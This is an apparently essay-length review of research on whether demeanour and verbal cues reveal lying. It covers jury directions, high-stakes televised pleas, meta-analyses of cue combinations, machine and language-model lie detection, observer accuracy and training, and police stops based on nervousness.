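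Jurors sometimes erred even when they considered the content of the evidence. Some thought the woman's account too detailed for a traumatised person. One suggested she could have made up her story to fit her bruises, and so treated the best evidence in her favour as a reason to doubt her. But interviews with 575 people who had served on real juries in New Zealand found that most had assessed witnesses carefully and paid attention to the content of the evidence.

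A juror who treats looking away, fidgeting or nervousness as a sign of lying will disbelieve honest people from some groups more often than from others. Chalmers and colleagues cite research in which people wrongly judged autistic adults deceptive for avoiding eye contact or fidgeting. Some people look away as a mark of respect, and members of minorities may be nervous because they expect to be stereotyped.

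### Telling people to ignore it

One proposed remedy is to hide every witness behind a screen so that jurors can only listen. Jurors would no longer see averted eyes or fidgeting, but they would still hear hesitation and emotion in the voice, which they also misread, and deaf jurors could not lip-read. Chalmers and colleagues prefer to improve the directions judges give. They want judges to stop advising jurors to consider body language and to explain why signs such as eye contact are unreliable, since jurors follow an instruction more readily when they know the reason for it. They also suggest giving the direction at the start of a trial, before jurors have settled on an account of what happened.

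Tests of such directions have had mixed results. In a 2009 experiment by Louise Ellison and Vanessa Munro, some mock jurors learned from a judge or an expert that rape victims react in many ways. These jurors talked less about the complainant's emotions than the others did, and more often suggested innocent reasons for her calm. But in an online study by Nitschke and colleagues in 2022, an instruction about trauma made people find complainants less credible, however emotional they were. The researchers thought it might have left people unsure how to judge the complainant and so more suspicious. The participants saw only written materials, and the published paper does not give the wording of the instruction, so it is hard to tell whether a better one would have worked.

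Evans Cameron and colleagues tested a written instruction like those that asylum officials receive. In a simulated refugee hearing, 275 students decided whether a claimant was credible and gave written reasons. Some were instructed not to rely on the claimant's appearance, presentation or demeanour. The instruction had no significant effect on whether students believed the claimant, how confident they were or how thoroughly they explained their decisions, but those who received it mentioned demeanour significantly less often in their reasons.

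The researchers suggest that, after the instruction, participants may have gone on judging the claimant by demeanour, knowingly or not, and only left it out of their explanations. In a real tribunal, this would make such decisions harder to appeal. The Pakistani man won his appeal partly because the first judge had written that he looked awkward. If that judge had known to omit the sentence, he could have reached the same decision for the same reason, and the appeal would have lost its main ground.

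The result has other explanations. The students may have stopped using demeanour and reached the same conclusions from the claimant's story. Or the instruction may have made some of them more trusting and others less, so the changes cancelled out. Students in a simulated hearing also differ from trained officials, who know that someone may review their reasons. But such officials have even more cause to leave out a forbidden reason. Ellison and Munro's more encouraging result is open to the same doubt, because it too came from what jurors said, and a juror who stops mentioning a woman's calm may still hold it against her.

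An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the demeanour as well as the instruction. An actor would give the same testimony twice, once calmly and once nervously, and people with and without the instruction would watch each version. If the instruction works, it should shrink the difference in how often people believe the two versions. If people only learn to keep quiet about demeanour, they will stop mentioning it in their reasons, but the difference will stay the same.

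## Do high stakes or several cues together make lies visible?

People who believe that lies show in behaviour object that the 2003 meta-analysis relied mostly on trivial lies and scored one cue at a time. A witness in a murder trial has much more to lose than a student who pretends to have enjoyed a film, and a judge takes in the witness's whole manner instead of counting blinks. If these objections are right, the faint cues found in the meta-analysis have little bearing on courts and police stations.

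### Motivated liars

DePaulo and her colleagues found some support for the first point when they compared groups of their experiments. Voice pitch and an impression of nervousness both depended on motivation. When liars had a special reason to succeed, such as a reward, pitch had a *d* of 0.59 and nervousness had a *d* of 0.35. Without such a reason, the *d* for nervousness was near zero. Cues were also stronger when people lied about a transgression, such as cheating or stealing, than when they lied about something innocent.

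A *d* of 0.35 is still small. With the midway cut-off used earlier, a nervous manner would raise a 10% suspicion of lying to 13%. But the stakes in a murder trial might make a nervous manner a much stronger sign of lying, so it matters whether the stakes caused the difference.

Comparing experiments with and without a reward for lying well can't show whether the reward itself raises a liar's pitch. Experimenters who offer a reward may also stage a theft or use a hostile interviewer, and either could raise pitch. Only about a dozen samples measured pitch, so each side of the comparison depends on a handful of laboratories.

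In experiments on lies about transgressions, guilt about the act can also be mistaken for the strain of lying. If everyone in a cheating experiment denies cheating, only the liars have cheated. A liar may be tense because she cheated, and might look just as tense if she confessed. To separate the two causes, experimenters would need a third group who cheated and admit it.

Experiments that deliberately vary motivation are better evidence. Hartwig and Bond (2014) describe two in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*. In 1981, Krauss found that more motivated liars were less able to convince observers. In 1983, DePaulo and colleagues found that observers caught motivated liars less often from their words alone, and more often when non-verbal behaviour was also available. Both results fit the idea that demeanour reveals lies.

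In 2006, Bond and DePaulo compared studies of speakers with low and high motivation, including some studies of real suspects. The speakers' motivation made no difference to how well observers told lies from truths. Motivated speakers looked more deceptive whether or not they were lying.

High stakes may frighten honest people as well as liars. Vrij has argued that a tense situation may affect both and hide any difference between them. Higher stakes make a sign more useful only if they raise its likelihood ratio.

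Some serious lies may still be unusually hard to tell convincingly. Markey (2022) gives several reasons to expect stronger cues when a killer calls emergency services to report the death. Strong emotion is difficult to fake, the caller has had little time to rehearse, and he probably doesn't know how an innocent caller would behave. This is a better argument for high-stakes cues than fear alone, because an innocent caller may also be frightened but has none of these difficulties. It still needs evidence from real cases.

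### Pleas for missing relatives

The most striking evidence of that kind comes from televised appeals for help over a missing or murdered relative. Leanne ten Brinke and Stephen Porter (2012), in *Cry Me a River*, collected footage of 78 people in four countries who had made such appeals. Courts later convicted 35 of them of involvement in the death, on evidence such as blood, security footage or a confession. For most of the other 43, a court convicted someone else. These convictions are much better evidence of who was lying than most studies of real lies have.

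Trained coders who did not know who was lying classified the expressions of the upper and lower face separately in each of 74,731 frames. Software counted the types of words speakers used. The strongest results came from the 52 people who directly asked the relative to make contact, an abductor to release the relative or the public to help. A killer who makes such an appeal is asking for something he knows is impossible.

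| During the direct appeal | Liars (26) | Honest pleaders (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised eyebrows, as in surprise | 15 people | 5 people |
| A smirk | 13 people | 6 people |
| Average length | 22 words | more than 45 words |
| Tentative words, such as "maybe" | 14% | about 5% |

The researchers interpret the raised eyebrows as a failed attempt to look sad. Grief lifts only the inner ends of the eyebrows, which is hard to do on purpose, while anyone can lift the whole brow. They suggest the smirk might show satisfaction at the death, or be nervous laughter. Liars also looked away 28% of the time and honest pleaders 14%, but individuals varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant.

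A formula that combined the four cues in the table identified 23 of the 26 liars and cleared 24 of the 26 honest pleaders, an accuracy of 90.4%. The likelihood ratio is 11.5, which would raise a 10% probability that someone is lying to 56%. No other combination of ordinary behaviour described so far separates liars from honest people nearly as well.

But ten Brinke and Porter chose the four cues because those cues separated the liars from the truth-tellers among these 52 people, and then fitted the formula to the same 52. They had 17 cues that were common enough to analyse. If all 17 were useless and unrelated to each other, the four strongest would still have correlations with lying of about 0.30, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.18 by chance. A formula that combined those four would sort about 70% of the 52 people correctly, but it wouldn't help to classify anyone else.

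The real formula did much better than 70%, so luck probably isn't the whole explanation. But the liars and honest pleaders also differed in whom they were speaking about. Of the 26 liars who made a direct appeal, 14 were speaking about a spouse or partner. None of the honest pleaders were, and most of them were speaking about a child or parent. A rule that called everyone speaking about a spouse or partner a liar, and everyone else honest, would have been right about 40 of the 52 people, or 77%, without looking at their faces. Some of the cues may therefore reflect how people talk about a missing spouse or partner rather than whether they are lying.

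Another reason for caution is that only one cue, tentative words, distinguished liars both in the pleas as a whole and in the direct appeals. Over the whole pleas, liars showed disgust more often and sadness less often, while raised eyebrows and smirks were informative only in the direct appeals.

The original researchers asked for tests on larger and different samples. Thirteen years later, *Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception* (ten Brinke, Sprigings and colleagues, 2025) tested the cues on new cases. It was a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the plan of the study before anyone knew the results, so a disappointing outcome couldn't keep it from being published. According to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, only some of the cues appeared again. Overall, the behaviours that had been 90% accurate in the first set of cases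 did no better than chance in the second.

Some cues recurred in the new cases, so this does not prove that killers plead just as innocent relatives do. A formula can fail because it gives too much weight to cues that don't recur, or because the new cases involve a different mix of relationships. But a detective would have had to use the formula on new cases, and it was useless on those. Ten Brinke herself concludes that nobody should assume signals from one group apply to everyone, especially in police interviews.

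Verbal cues can also fail to replicate. In one study, researchers asked ferry passengers to lie or tell the truth about their travel plans, and the truth tellers mentioned more specific times. Kleinberg, Warmelink and colleagues (2018), in *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment*, closely copied the setting, questions and scoring and found no such difference. Their experiment had a 77% chance of detecting the original effect, which is good for this field, but it could still have missed a real effect by chance.

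### Adding up weak cues

The other reply to the meta-analysis is that observers can combine cues. If ten cues were each as strong as a nervous impression (*d* = 0.27) and unrelated to each other, their total would have a *d* of 0.27 × √10, or 0.85. An observer using the midway cut-off would then be right 66.5% of the time.

Cues to lying are seldom unrelated, because the same fear may raise the pitch of the voice, make it sound strained and leave the whole person looking tense. A second sign of the same fear adds little. If each pair of cues has a correlation of *r* among liars and among truth tellers, the combined strength becomes

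$$d_{\text{total}} = \frac{d\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)r}}$$

Even a modest correlation of 0.3 makes a large difference:

| Number of cues | Accuracy if unrelated | Accuracy if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 62% | 58% |
| 10 | 67% | 59% |
| 20 | 73% | 59% |
| 100 | 91% | 60% |

When cues are correlated, accuracy stops improving at about 60% however many an observer measures, whereas enough unrelated cues could in principle reveal almost any lie. Combining cues with different causes, such as a smirk and vague wording, is more useful, which was part of the reasoning behind the study of missing relatives.

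### Nearly 70% in 144 samples

Hartwig and Bond gathered every English-language study they could find in which researchers had used a formula to predict lying from at least two cues. The studies covered 144 samples and about 9,400 speakers, including those in the televised pleas. The correlation between the formulas' predictions and the truth averaged 0.52, on a scale from 0 to 1. After correcting for the advantage each formula gained from being fitted to its own sample, they estimated accuracy at 67.9%. At that accuracy, a verdict of "liar" would raise the probability that someone is lying from 10% to 19%.

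Most of this evidence concerns what people said or wrote rather than their demeanour. In the average study, 48% of the cues concerned the content of speech, 14% came from written text, 20% from visible behaviour, 11% from the voice and 7% from overall impressions. The mix of cues made no reliable difference to accuracy, but Hartwig and Bond give no separate figure for formulas that used demeanour alone.

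They also did not test the formulas on new speakers, but only estimated how well the formulas would do. Such estimates need a large allowance for luck. In a sample of 64 people, about the average size here, a formula that combines ten useless cues will typically show a correlation of 0.40 with lying by chance, which is uncomfortably close to 0.52.

The estimate depends heavily on whether sample size means the number of messages or the number of speakers. With the average number of messages (187) and the average number of cues (10.6), their correction gives an accuracy of about 69%. But some speakers supplied many messages. One study had 8,406 utterances from only 32 people, and a formula can end up fitted to those people's habits instead of to signs of lying. With the average number of speakers (64), the correction gives about 60%, which would raise a 10% suspicion to only 14%. The studies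 differ too much in size for averages to show which figure is nearer the truth, but "nearly 70%" looks optimistic for someone the researchers have never met.

The strongest cue in each sample had an average correlation of 0.43 with lying, so the other cues added little. That correlation is equivalent to a *d* of 0.95, far above the values in the 2003 meta-analysis. The difference is probably mainly because Hartwig and Bond used whichever cue happened to be strongest in each sample, while DePaulo and her colleagues averaged the same cue across samples.

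### The same accuracy at every level of stakes

Formulas that combine several cues worked about as well on serious lies as on others. The correlation was 0.55 in samples with highly motivated liars, 0.48 with moderately motivated ones and 0.54 where liars had no special motivation. It was 0.55 for lies told with strong emotion and 0.51 for the others. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Hartwig and Bond conclude that critics can't dismiss laboratory research as artificial.

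The result is evidence against any claim that high stakes make lies obvious. It is weaker evidence against a modest effect, because only 16 samples had highly motivated liars. Those samples all came from natural settings, typically criminal investigations, so this comparison, too, is between studies that differ in many ways besides motivation.

The correlations for these groups also lack the correction for luck, which matters more in small samples. One of the 16 groups consists of 16 police suspects and has a correlation of 0.82. Five useless cues fitted to 16 people would typically give a correlation of 0.58 by chance. This inflation could hide a real difference between high and low stakes, or create a false one.

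Each of these studies used a different formula, and the formulas fit their own samples about equally well. If liars blinked more in one study and less in another, each formula could still be 70% accurate in its own study, and the average accuracy would make lies look equally detectable everywhere. But an officer who applied one study's formula in the other setting would do worse than chance. Porter and ten Brinke have suggested that serious lies may come with different signs from trivial ones, and Hartwig and Bond left that possibility open.

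### Programs that read faces and words

Hartwig and Bond excluded machine learning, in which a program uses examples that people have labelled as lies or truths to work out its own combination of features. Such a program may use far more features than a human coder, including movements too small to notice. With more features, there are also far more chances that one will match the labels by coincidence and be treated as a sign of lying.

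In 28 studies of programs that detect lies from the face, the average dataset contained 52 people. Average accuracy ranged from 62% to 73%, depending on the type of program. Even without overfitting, a result of 70% on 52 people has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The studies also generally did not report false alarms and missed lies separately, so a police force could not tell how many innocent people such a program would accuse.

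A program that works on one set of videos may do less well on another. The 2025 project *Comparing OpenFace and Deep Learning Models for Deception Detection in Video Calls* used recordings of mock online sales meetings in which participants lied on instruction. OpenFace, a program that measures facial muscle movements, did well on these recordings, but a neural network that measures the same movements did better on less controlled ones. The mock meetings may resemble a video call more than a trial does, but leakage theorists consider people who lie on instruction uninformative.

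Large language models can judge what people say without special training on lies. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave four of them, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 700 statements from five existing datasets. The datasets contained hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and two sets of interviews. In half the trials, the model first received relevant passages from major works on one of seven theories of deception. The models judged 54.5% of statements correctly with the passages and 54.6% without them.

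The theory the models read affected how often they called statements true. With passages on Levine's own theory, which holds that people are honest and believe each other by default, they called 88% of statements true. With passages on a theory that liars avoid details someone could check, they called 32% true. The models evidently used the passages, but this did not help them tell lies from truths. They saw only text, so this was not a fair test of Ekman's theory that lies show in the face. Newer models might also do better.

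Markowitz and Levine describe a much higher figure from a 2025 study by Miah and colleagues, in which language models were nearly 80% accurate on the court testimony but only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. High stakes could explain the gap, but so could other things. Researchers have used the court dataset repeatedly since 2015, which gives them many chances to choose methods that happen to suit it. The language models may also have been trained on reports of the trials. And where a verdict determines whether a clip is labelled a lie, the models may partly learn what makes jurors disbelieve people.

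### A test that could settle it

Researchers could test the effect of stakes by randomly assigning both liars and truth tellers to high or low stakes, with the same interviewer and questions. The truth tellers must also have something to lose if nobody believes them. Before the interviews, the researchers would publish one formula that uses only demeanour and another that uses only words, with the weights set using data from earlier speakers. Another laboratory would then apply both formulas to new speakers.

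If high stakes make lies visible, the demeanour formula should be more accurate in the high-stakes group, not just classify more people as liars. The experiment would need about 560 people at each level of stakes to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 68%. All 144 samples were much smaller than that.

No ethics committee would allow an experiment with stakes like those of a murder inquiry, so researchers would also have to test the same formulas on real cases with independent evidence of who lied. The honest speakers should be in the same position as the liars, for example husbands whose wives were killed by someone else. Such speakers would take a long time to find, since only one of the 43 honest pleaders in the 2012 study was speaking about a spouse or partner.

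## Can observers read the cues that exist?

A formula that combines several cues sorts perhaps 60% to 68% of statements correctly. A juror has no such formula and usually hears each answer once. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people tried to tell strangers' lies from truths without equipment or training. They were right about 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

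In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 speakers, half of whom were lying. Each clip lasted just under a minute, and the observers had never seen the speakers before. The best group in any study averaged 73% accuracy and the worst 31%, but most of that spread came from small studies. Bond and DePaulo estimated that true accuracy varies between studies with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. If so, accuracy falls between 45% and 63% in nearly all the situations researchers have tried, and ordinary people don't detect lies well in any of them.

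Observers recognised 61.3% of the truths and 47.6% of the lies, so they mistook 38.7% of the truths for lies. A verdict of "liar" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.23 (47.6/38.7), which raises the probability that someone is lying from 10% to 12%. A tense manner alone would raise it by the same amount.

Bond and DePaulo think it wrong to dismiss observers' ability to tell lies from truths. They calculate a *d* of about 0.40, which is larger than most effects in social psychology. But that figure measures observers' success relative to the differences between observers, which are so small that even slight success looks large. A measure of how much more honest truths look than lies gives 0.24, a little below the 0.27 for an impression of tension.

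### What the picture adds

In Bond and DePaulo's results, observers believed 63% of statements when they only heard the speaker, 52% when they only saw her and 56% when they did both. Vrij and Fisher misread these figures as accuracy rates. The accuracy rates are much closer together. Both columns below adjust for other differences between the studies.

| What observers had | Statements judged true | Judgements that were correct |
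|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 52% | 50% |
| Sound only | 63% | 54% |
| Picture and sound | 56% | 54% |

Better evidence comes from experiments that gave different observers the same statements in different forms, and it supports the same conclusion. People who only saw the speaker did worse than people who heard her or read a transcript. Seeing the speaker as well as hearing her made no reliable difference. Observers also did no better when they saw only the speaker's body than when they saw only her face, although Ekman and Friesen had expected the body to reveal more.

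The 47 comparisons of sound alone with sound and picture together have not shown that seeing a speaker's face helps, though a very small benefit could have escaped notice. These results therefore don't support the Canadian court's assumption that a judge needs to see a witness's face.

Knowing how someone normally behaves helps a little. In experiments, observers who had already seen the speaker were right 55.9% of the time, against 52.3% for those who had not. Leggatt's remark that longer observation does not help therefore needs qualifying, but a gain of under four points would not justify a judge's reliance on having watched a witness for a morning.

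### The tendency to believe

Observers judged about 57% of statements true, though in most studies only half were. Levine explains this with his truth-default theory, which holds that people don't normally consider whether a statement is a lie. They believe it unless something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to deceive or a conflict with what they already know. He thinks this is sensible, because most people are honest most of the time and a small number of people tell a large share of the lies.

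Believing people leads to more mistakes when more of them lie. Observers who recognise 61.3% of truths and 47.6% of lies will be right 60% of the time if nine statements in ten are true, but only 49% of the time if one in ten is true. Someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time in the first case. Experiments in which half the speakers lie therefore make trust seem more error-prone than it usually is.

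Levine's theory fits everyday conversation better than it fits these experiments, where researchers told people to look for lies. Bond and DePaulo explain the same tendency differently. They argue that people are reluctant to call a statement a lie because doing so accuses the speaker of being a liar. They add that people imagine liars as tormented by guilt and fear, while most speakers in an experiment look comfortable.

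Unlike a general habit of trust, this second account explains why people believe speakers less when they can see but not hear them. With only a picture, an observer has little to go on except whether the speaker looks troubled. In picture-only studies, observers believed 54% of speakers who had no special reason to succeed and 47% of those who did. Motivation made no difference to how truthful speakers sounded. The two accounts are compatible, and under either, a witness in court, who has a strong interest in being believed, may lose the benefit of the doubt.

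### Professionals and prodigies

About one group in eight in the meta-analysis consisted of people whose jobs should make them good at detecting lies, such as police officers. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) reports that these 2,842 people did no better than anyone else. Professionals also hold much the same beliefs about liars as the public. Prisoners are a partial exception. In research cited by Vrij and Fisher, they did not associate lying with more hand and body movement, unlike other people. They may have had more opportunity to find out which lies work.

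A few people could still be much better than average at detecting lies. *Lie defectives*, a Science News article, describes a dispute about this. Ekman and his colleague Maureen O'Sullivan reported that a minority of psychotherapists quickly recognise lies about feelings, and that some police officers are good at recognising lies about crimes. O'Sullivan says that researchers will find considerable differences in ability if they test the right people. Bond and DePaulo devised a method of estimating how much people's scores would vary on an endless test, where luck would no longer matter. They applied it to 142 earlier studies and concluded that people barely differ in their ability to detect lies.

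Luck can produce apparent talent. If 1,000 people each judge 16 statements, with a 54% chance of being right each time, about 23 of them will get at least 13 right (81% or better). On a second test, those 23 will average about 54%, whereas people with real talent would score well again. The second test should ideally use new speakers and an examiner who does not know the first scores.

O'Sullivan's point is harder to dismiss if the talent is limited to particular kinds of lie. A therapist who reads concealed distress well might do no better than chance with students lying about their opinions, and a meta-analysis full of studies of such students would not reveal her skill. But those who claim the talent exists need to show that the same people repeatedly succeed with the kind of lie they are supposed to be good at detecting.

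### Wrong cues or too few cues?

Observers might fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong cues, for example by watching the eyes when the eyes reveal nothing. Or they might fail because liars and truth tellers behave so similarly that there is little to find. A police force could address the first problem by teaching officers which cues to watch, but teaching can't fix the second.

Hartwig and Bond tested the two explanations with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people judge things they can't observe directly. A doctor can't see a disease but can see symptoms that accompany it more or less reliably. Similarly, an observer can't see whether a speaker is honest and has to judge through cues, which are the lens in the model.

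Each cue has one correlation with lying and another with being judged a liar. The number of details in an account, for example, has a correlation of −0.20 with lying, because liars give fewer details, and −0.37 with being judged a liar, because observers distrust accounts with few details. Observers are right to use this cue, but they give it too much weight.

With many cues, the analysis has three parts. Researchers use a formula to predict from the cues who is lying, and measure how closely its predictions match the truth. They use another formula to predict from the same cues whom observers will call a liar, and measure how closely that one matches the observers' verdicts. Then they compare the two sets of predictions with each other. This last correlation, the matching index or *G*, is high if observers use the cues that really accompany lying. If the errors of the two formulas are unrelated,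 then

$$r_{\text{accuracy}} = R_{\text{lying}} \times R_{\text{verdict}} \times G$$

All four quantities are correlations. Hartwig and Bond compared their values for lies with averages from research on judgements of many other things.

| Quantity | Lies | Other judgements |
|---|---|---|
| How well the cues predict the truth | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| How well the cues predict the verdict | 0.63 | 0.81 |
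| Match between the two predictions | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy of the observers | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Hartwig and Bond conclude that observers fail mostly because there are few good cues to lying. If observers' judgments matched the real cues perfectly and nothing else changed, accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. If the cues predicted lying as well as they predict other things, it would rise to 0.47.

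The 0.93 deserves less trust than the rest of the table because Hartwig and Bond calculated it rather than measured it. They divided the observers' accuracy by the other two figures, which came from different sets of studies. They note that if the two formulas' errors are slightly related, as they are in other fields, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Another problem is that the accuracy figure of 0.21 comes from Bond and DePaulo's *d* of about 0.40, which measures success against differences between observers, while the other two figures concern differences between speakers.

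A simpler comparison supports their conclusion better. For 57 cues, Hartwig and Bond compared how strongly each cue was associated with lying and how strongly it was associated with being judged a liar. The two measures had a correlation of 0.59, which rose to 0.72 in the 25 samples where researchers had measured both for the same speakers. Observers gave almost every cue more weight than it deserved, but they did not mistake any reliable sign of honesty for a sign of lying.

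That agreement is an average, though. In individual samples it ranged from 0.97 down to −0.68, and observers were more accurate where it was higher. Agreement was poor in the second ferry experiment, where the smugglers looked calmer than the others but observers tended to pick out people who seemed nervous. They were right only 39% of the time, which is worse than chance. So relying on the wrong cues can make observers fail in a particular setting, even if it doesn't explain why people are poor lie detectors in general.

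The model also doesn't show that observers do as well as the cues allow. With the midway cut-off used earlier, a correlation of 0.36 is equivalent to an accuracy of about 65%, while observers manage 54%. Unlike a person, a formula applies the same weights to everyone, but it also works from careful measurements that someone watching a witness live could hardly make.

### Why people still name the eyes

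The worldwide survey seems to contradict this. In 51 of the 58 countries, people asked how they can tell that someone is lying most often mentioned averted eyes, which are useless as a sign of lying. If people act on this belief, they must be using the wrong cue.

The survey asked people what they believe, while Hartwig and Bond examined which cues correlate with observers' verdicts. Looking away had a correlation of 0.28 with being judged a liar, weaker than 30 of the other cues they examined. The correlations were stronger for seeming incompetent (0.59) and seeming ambivalent (0.49), which hardly anyone mentions in a survey. Observers also tended to believe plausible stories (−0.47).

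Both findings can be true because people often don't know what has influenced them. Someone asked to explain how she spots liars will give a rule she has heard, and the rule about the eyes is easy to state. When she watches a witness, she takes in the story, the voice and the general impression, and may decide without thinking much about the eyes. This is another reason to treat jurors' explanations with caution. Even a widespread belief about eye contact can also have little effect on the verdict if most speakers hold eye contact normally.

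These are correlations, so they don't show what caused the verdicts. Speakers who seem incompetent probably also tell worse stories, and an observer might be reacting to the story. Finding out which behaviour matters takes an experiment that changes one behaviour and leaves everything else the same.

### What training does

Training people to read cues generally achieves little, as we would expect if observers already use roughly the right ones. Vrij and Fisher cite a meta-analysis in which training in non-verbal cues had a small positive effect and training in verbal cues a medium one. The difference fits the evidence that words carry more information than demeanour.

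Even a small improvement after training may not come from the cues taught. Hartwig and Bond describe a 2005 experiment by Levine and colleagues in which some observers learned real cues and others learned invented ones, and both groups improved slightly. Perhaps anyone who has just taken a course pays closer attention. A study that compares trained people only with untrained people cannot separate this effect from the effect of the cues.

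Training can also make observers less accurate. A widely used interrogation manual by Inbau and colleagues lists signs of lying such as averted eyes, shifts of posture and a hand over the mouth. In one experiment, observers who had learned the manual's visual cues did worse than untrained observers. In another study, British police officers watched interviews with real suspects, and those who named more of the manual's cues were worse at telling lies from truths.

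The large gain among the Swedish police trainees came from a different kind of training, in when to reveal evidence. Hartwig and Bond recommend this approach generally because the cues are the weakest part of the model, and it gives observers better ones.

### Honest people who look wrong

Observers judge honesty with 54% accuracy, and they misjudge some people more often than others. Some honest people behave in every interview in a way that observers distrust. One explanation is that unusual behaviour makes an observer look for a reason, and lying comes readily to mind.

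In *Atypical behaviours found in some mental health conditions negatively affect judgments* (2022), Lim, Young and Brewer tested four behaviours that are common in conditions such as autism, social anxiety, schizophrenia and depression. They filmed six actors answering questions about an envelope containing $20. None of the actors had taken the money. Each actor recorded the interview once normally and once with each behaviour. 392 people then watched one film each. About half rated how deceptive the speaker was, and the rest rated credibility.

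Repetitive movements such as rocking and scratching made an honest actor seem more deceptive (*d* = 0.70), although fidgeting has almost no connection with lying. An effect of this size means that an observer would rate the fidgeting version as more deceptive than the normal one about 69% of the time. Talking at length about palm trees, which imitated the way some autistic people return to a favourite subject, also made actors seem more deceptive (*d* = 0.53).

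Flat affect, meaning very little expression in the face or voice, made the actors seem less caring (0.67) but not deceptive. This could still hurt a defendant, because judges treat remorse as a reason for a lighter sentence, and someone with depression or schizophrenia may feel remorse without showing it.

Looking away had no statistically significant effect either, which fits Hartwig and Bond's finding that it influences judgements less than people claim. But only about 40 people rated each version for deception, so the experiment could not rule out a fairly large effect. It also used actors who imitated the behaviour, so it does not show how large the penalty is for people who really have these conditions. Observers in this experiment often knew what had swayed them. Of those who judged the fidgeting actors' honesty, 69% mentioned the movements.

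Fixed physical features also influence observers. Hartwig and Bond found that people with baby faces were less likely to be taken for liars (a correlation of −0.37 across 14 samples). The 57-cue comparison could not include this feature because earlier research on real lies had not covered it. Leaving out some of the observers' prejudices may make their judgement look better than it is.

Evidence is mixed on whether speaking a foreign language makes people seem less credible. Psychologists in Stockholm showed people a film of a violent assault and interviewed them as witnesses, some in their native Swedish and others in English. None had any reason to lie, and the two groups of witnesses remembered the assault equally accurately. Swedish raters still found those who spoke English less credible, by 0.36 standard deviations, perhaps partly because the raters were also listening in a foreign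 language. In the five samples on foreign speech that Hartwig and Bond found, foreign speech had no reliable effect on whether observers thought someone was lying.

The Stockholm researchers then coded 12 behaviours in 680 statements by 36 of these witnesses. The witnesses who spoke English did not fidget or look away more than the others, so their manner did not explain the lower ratings. None of the behaviours was reliably linked to how credible the witness seemed, though this result is weak because only five or six people rated each witness. Nor did any of the behaviours separate correct testimony from incorrect. The earlier finding about fidgeting and shifting eyes comes from these same statements. A judge who accepts that a witness is sincere therefore has no good reason to expect the witness's manner to show whether the memory is correct.

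Bingham worried that observers would misread the manners of the foreign witnesses. The evidence above doesn't directly measure how observers misread people from another culture. But if unusual behaviour arouses suspicion, his worry is well founded, because behaviour that is ordinary in one country may be unusual in another.

### What better observers would have to do

People can judge honesty very well when they have better evidence than behaviour. In *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013), observers who knew what each speaker stood to gain by lying, and also saw the speaker's behaviour, were right almost every time. Another experiment in the paper confirmed that the behaviour had not given the speakers away. However, the researchers had designed an incentive that predicted who would lie, whereas a murder suspect has the same incentive to deny the crime whether or not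 he did it.

To show that people can learn to read demeanour itself, researchers would have to train one group in real cues and another in invented ones, then test both on speakers whose behaviour was not used to choose the cues. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 54% to 60% would take at least 1,060 judgements from each group, or about 67 people judging 16 statements each. The real number would be higher because judgements of the same speaker are not independent. The researchers should also report errors about liars and truth tellers separately, because the training might only make people more suspicious.

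The honest speakers should include people who fidget, people who avoid eye contact and people testifying in a second language. Otherwise a course could raise the average score while making police officers worse at judging those people.

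## Can nervous behaviour show intent? Police stops and airport screening

Police officers and airport screeners often have to judge people who have said nothing. They are also trying to detect intent, which is harder than detecting a lie because the act hasn't happened yet. A detective can check a suspect's account of a burglary against fingerprints and a neighbour's memory. There is no comparable evidence for an attack that someone plans to carry out later that day, and that person may still change their mind.

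Hostile intent is also very rare, so researchers can't film a group of real attackers before they attack. Instead, they study smugglers, thieves or volunteers with a secret task and hope that attackers behave the same way.

### Nervousness as grounds for a stop

In September 1995, four police cars drove through a part of Chicago known for drug dealing. A man named Wardlow, who was standing beside a building holding an opaque bag, looked towards the officers and ran. Two of them cornered him, and one squeezed the bag and felt a gun. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), American police may briefly stop someone if they have reasonable suspicion of a crime, which requires less evidence than an arrest but more than a hunch. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the officers had reasonable suspicion to stop him.

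Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote for the majority that "nervous, evasive behavior is a pertinent factor" in reasonable suspicion, and that headlong flight is the most extreme form of evasion. He accepted that innocent people sometimes run, but said that courts had no empirical studies of what suspicious behaviour shows, so judges and officers had to rely on common sense. His claim about the lack of studies was more accurate for flight than for nervousness, which psychologists had been studying for decades.

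Justice Stevens, writing for the other four, agreed that flight can justify a stop but doesn't always. He thought the officer's testimony was too weak to justify this one, since the officer couldn't remember whether his car was marked. People also run to catch a bus or escape a storm, and some, particularly members of minorities, believe that any contact with the police is dangerous. That fear raises the share of innocent people who run, which lowers the likelihood ratio. A high-crime neighbourhood may therefore make running weaker evidence of guilt, but the majority considered only that it may make guilt more probable before anyone runs.

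Finding the gun doesn't show that running is a good sign of crime either. Judges mostly see the stops that turned something up, because people the police search and release have no charge to contest. According to figures Stevens cited, one New York police unit made 45,000 stops in two years, about 9,500 of which led to an arrest.

Later courts have given nervousness less weight but still consider it. In *United States v. Richardson* (2004), a federal appeals court called it an unreliable indicator, especially at traffic stops, where many drivers with nothing to hide are nervous. In *United States v. Simpson* (2010), another federal appeals court added that officers judge nervousness subjectively. That court still gives extreme nervousness more weight, and upheld Simpson's detention partly because of it. The earlier arithmetic modestly supports this distinction, since a conspicuously tense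 manner was somewhat better evidence of lying than a mildly tense one.

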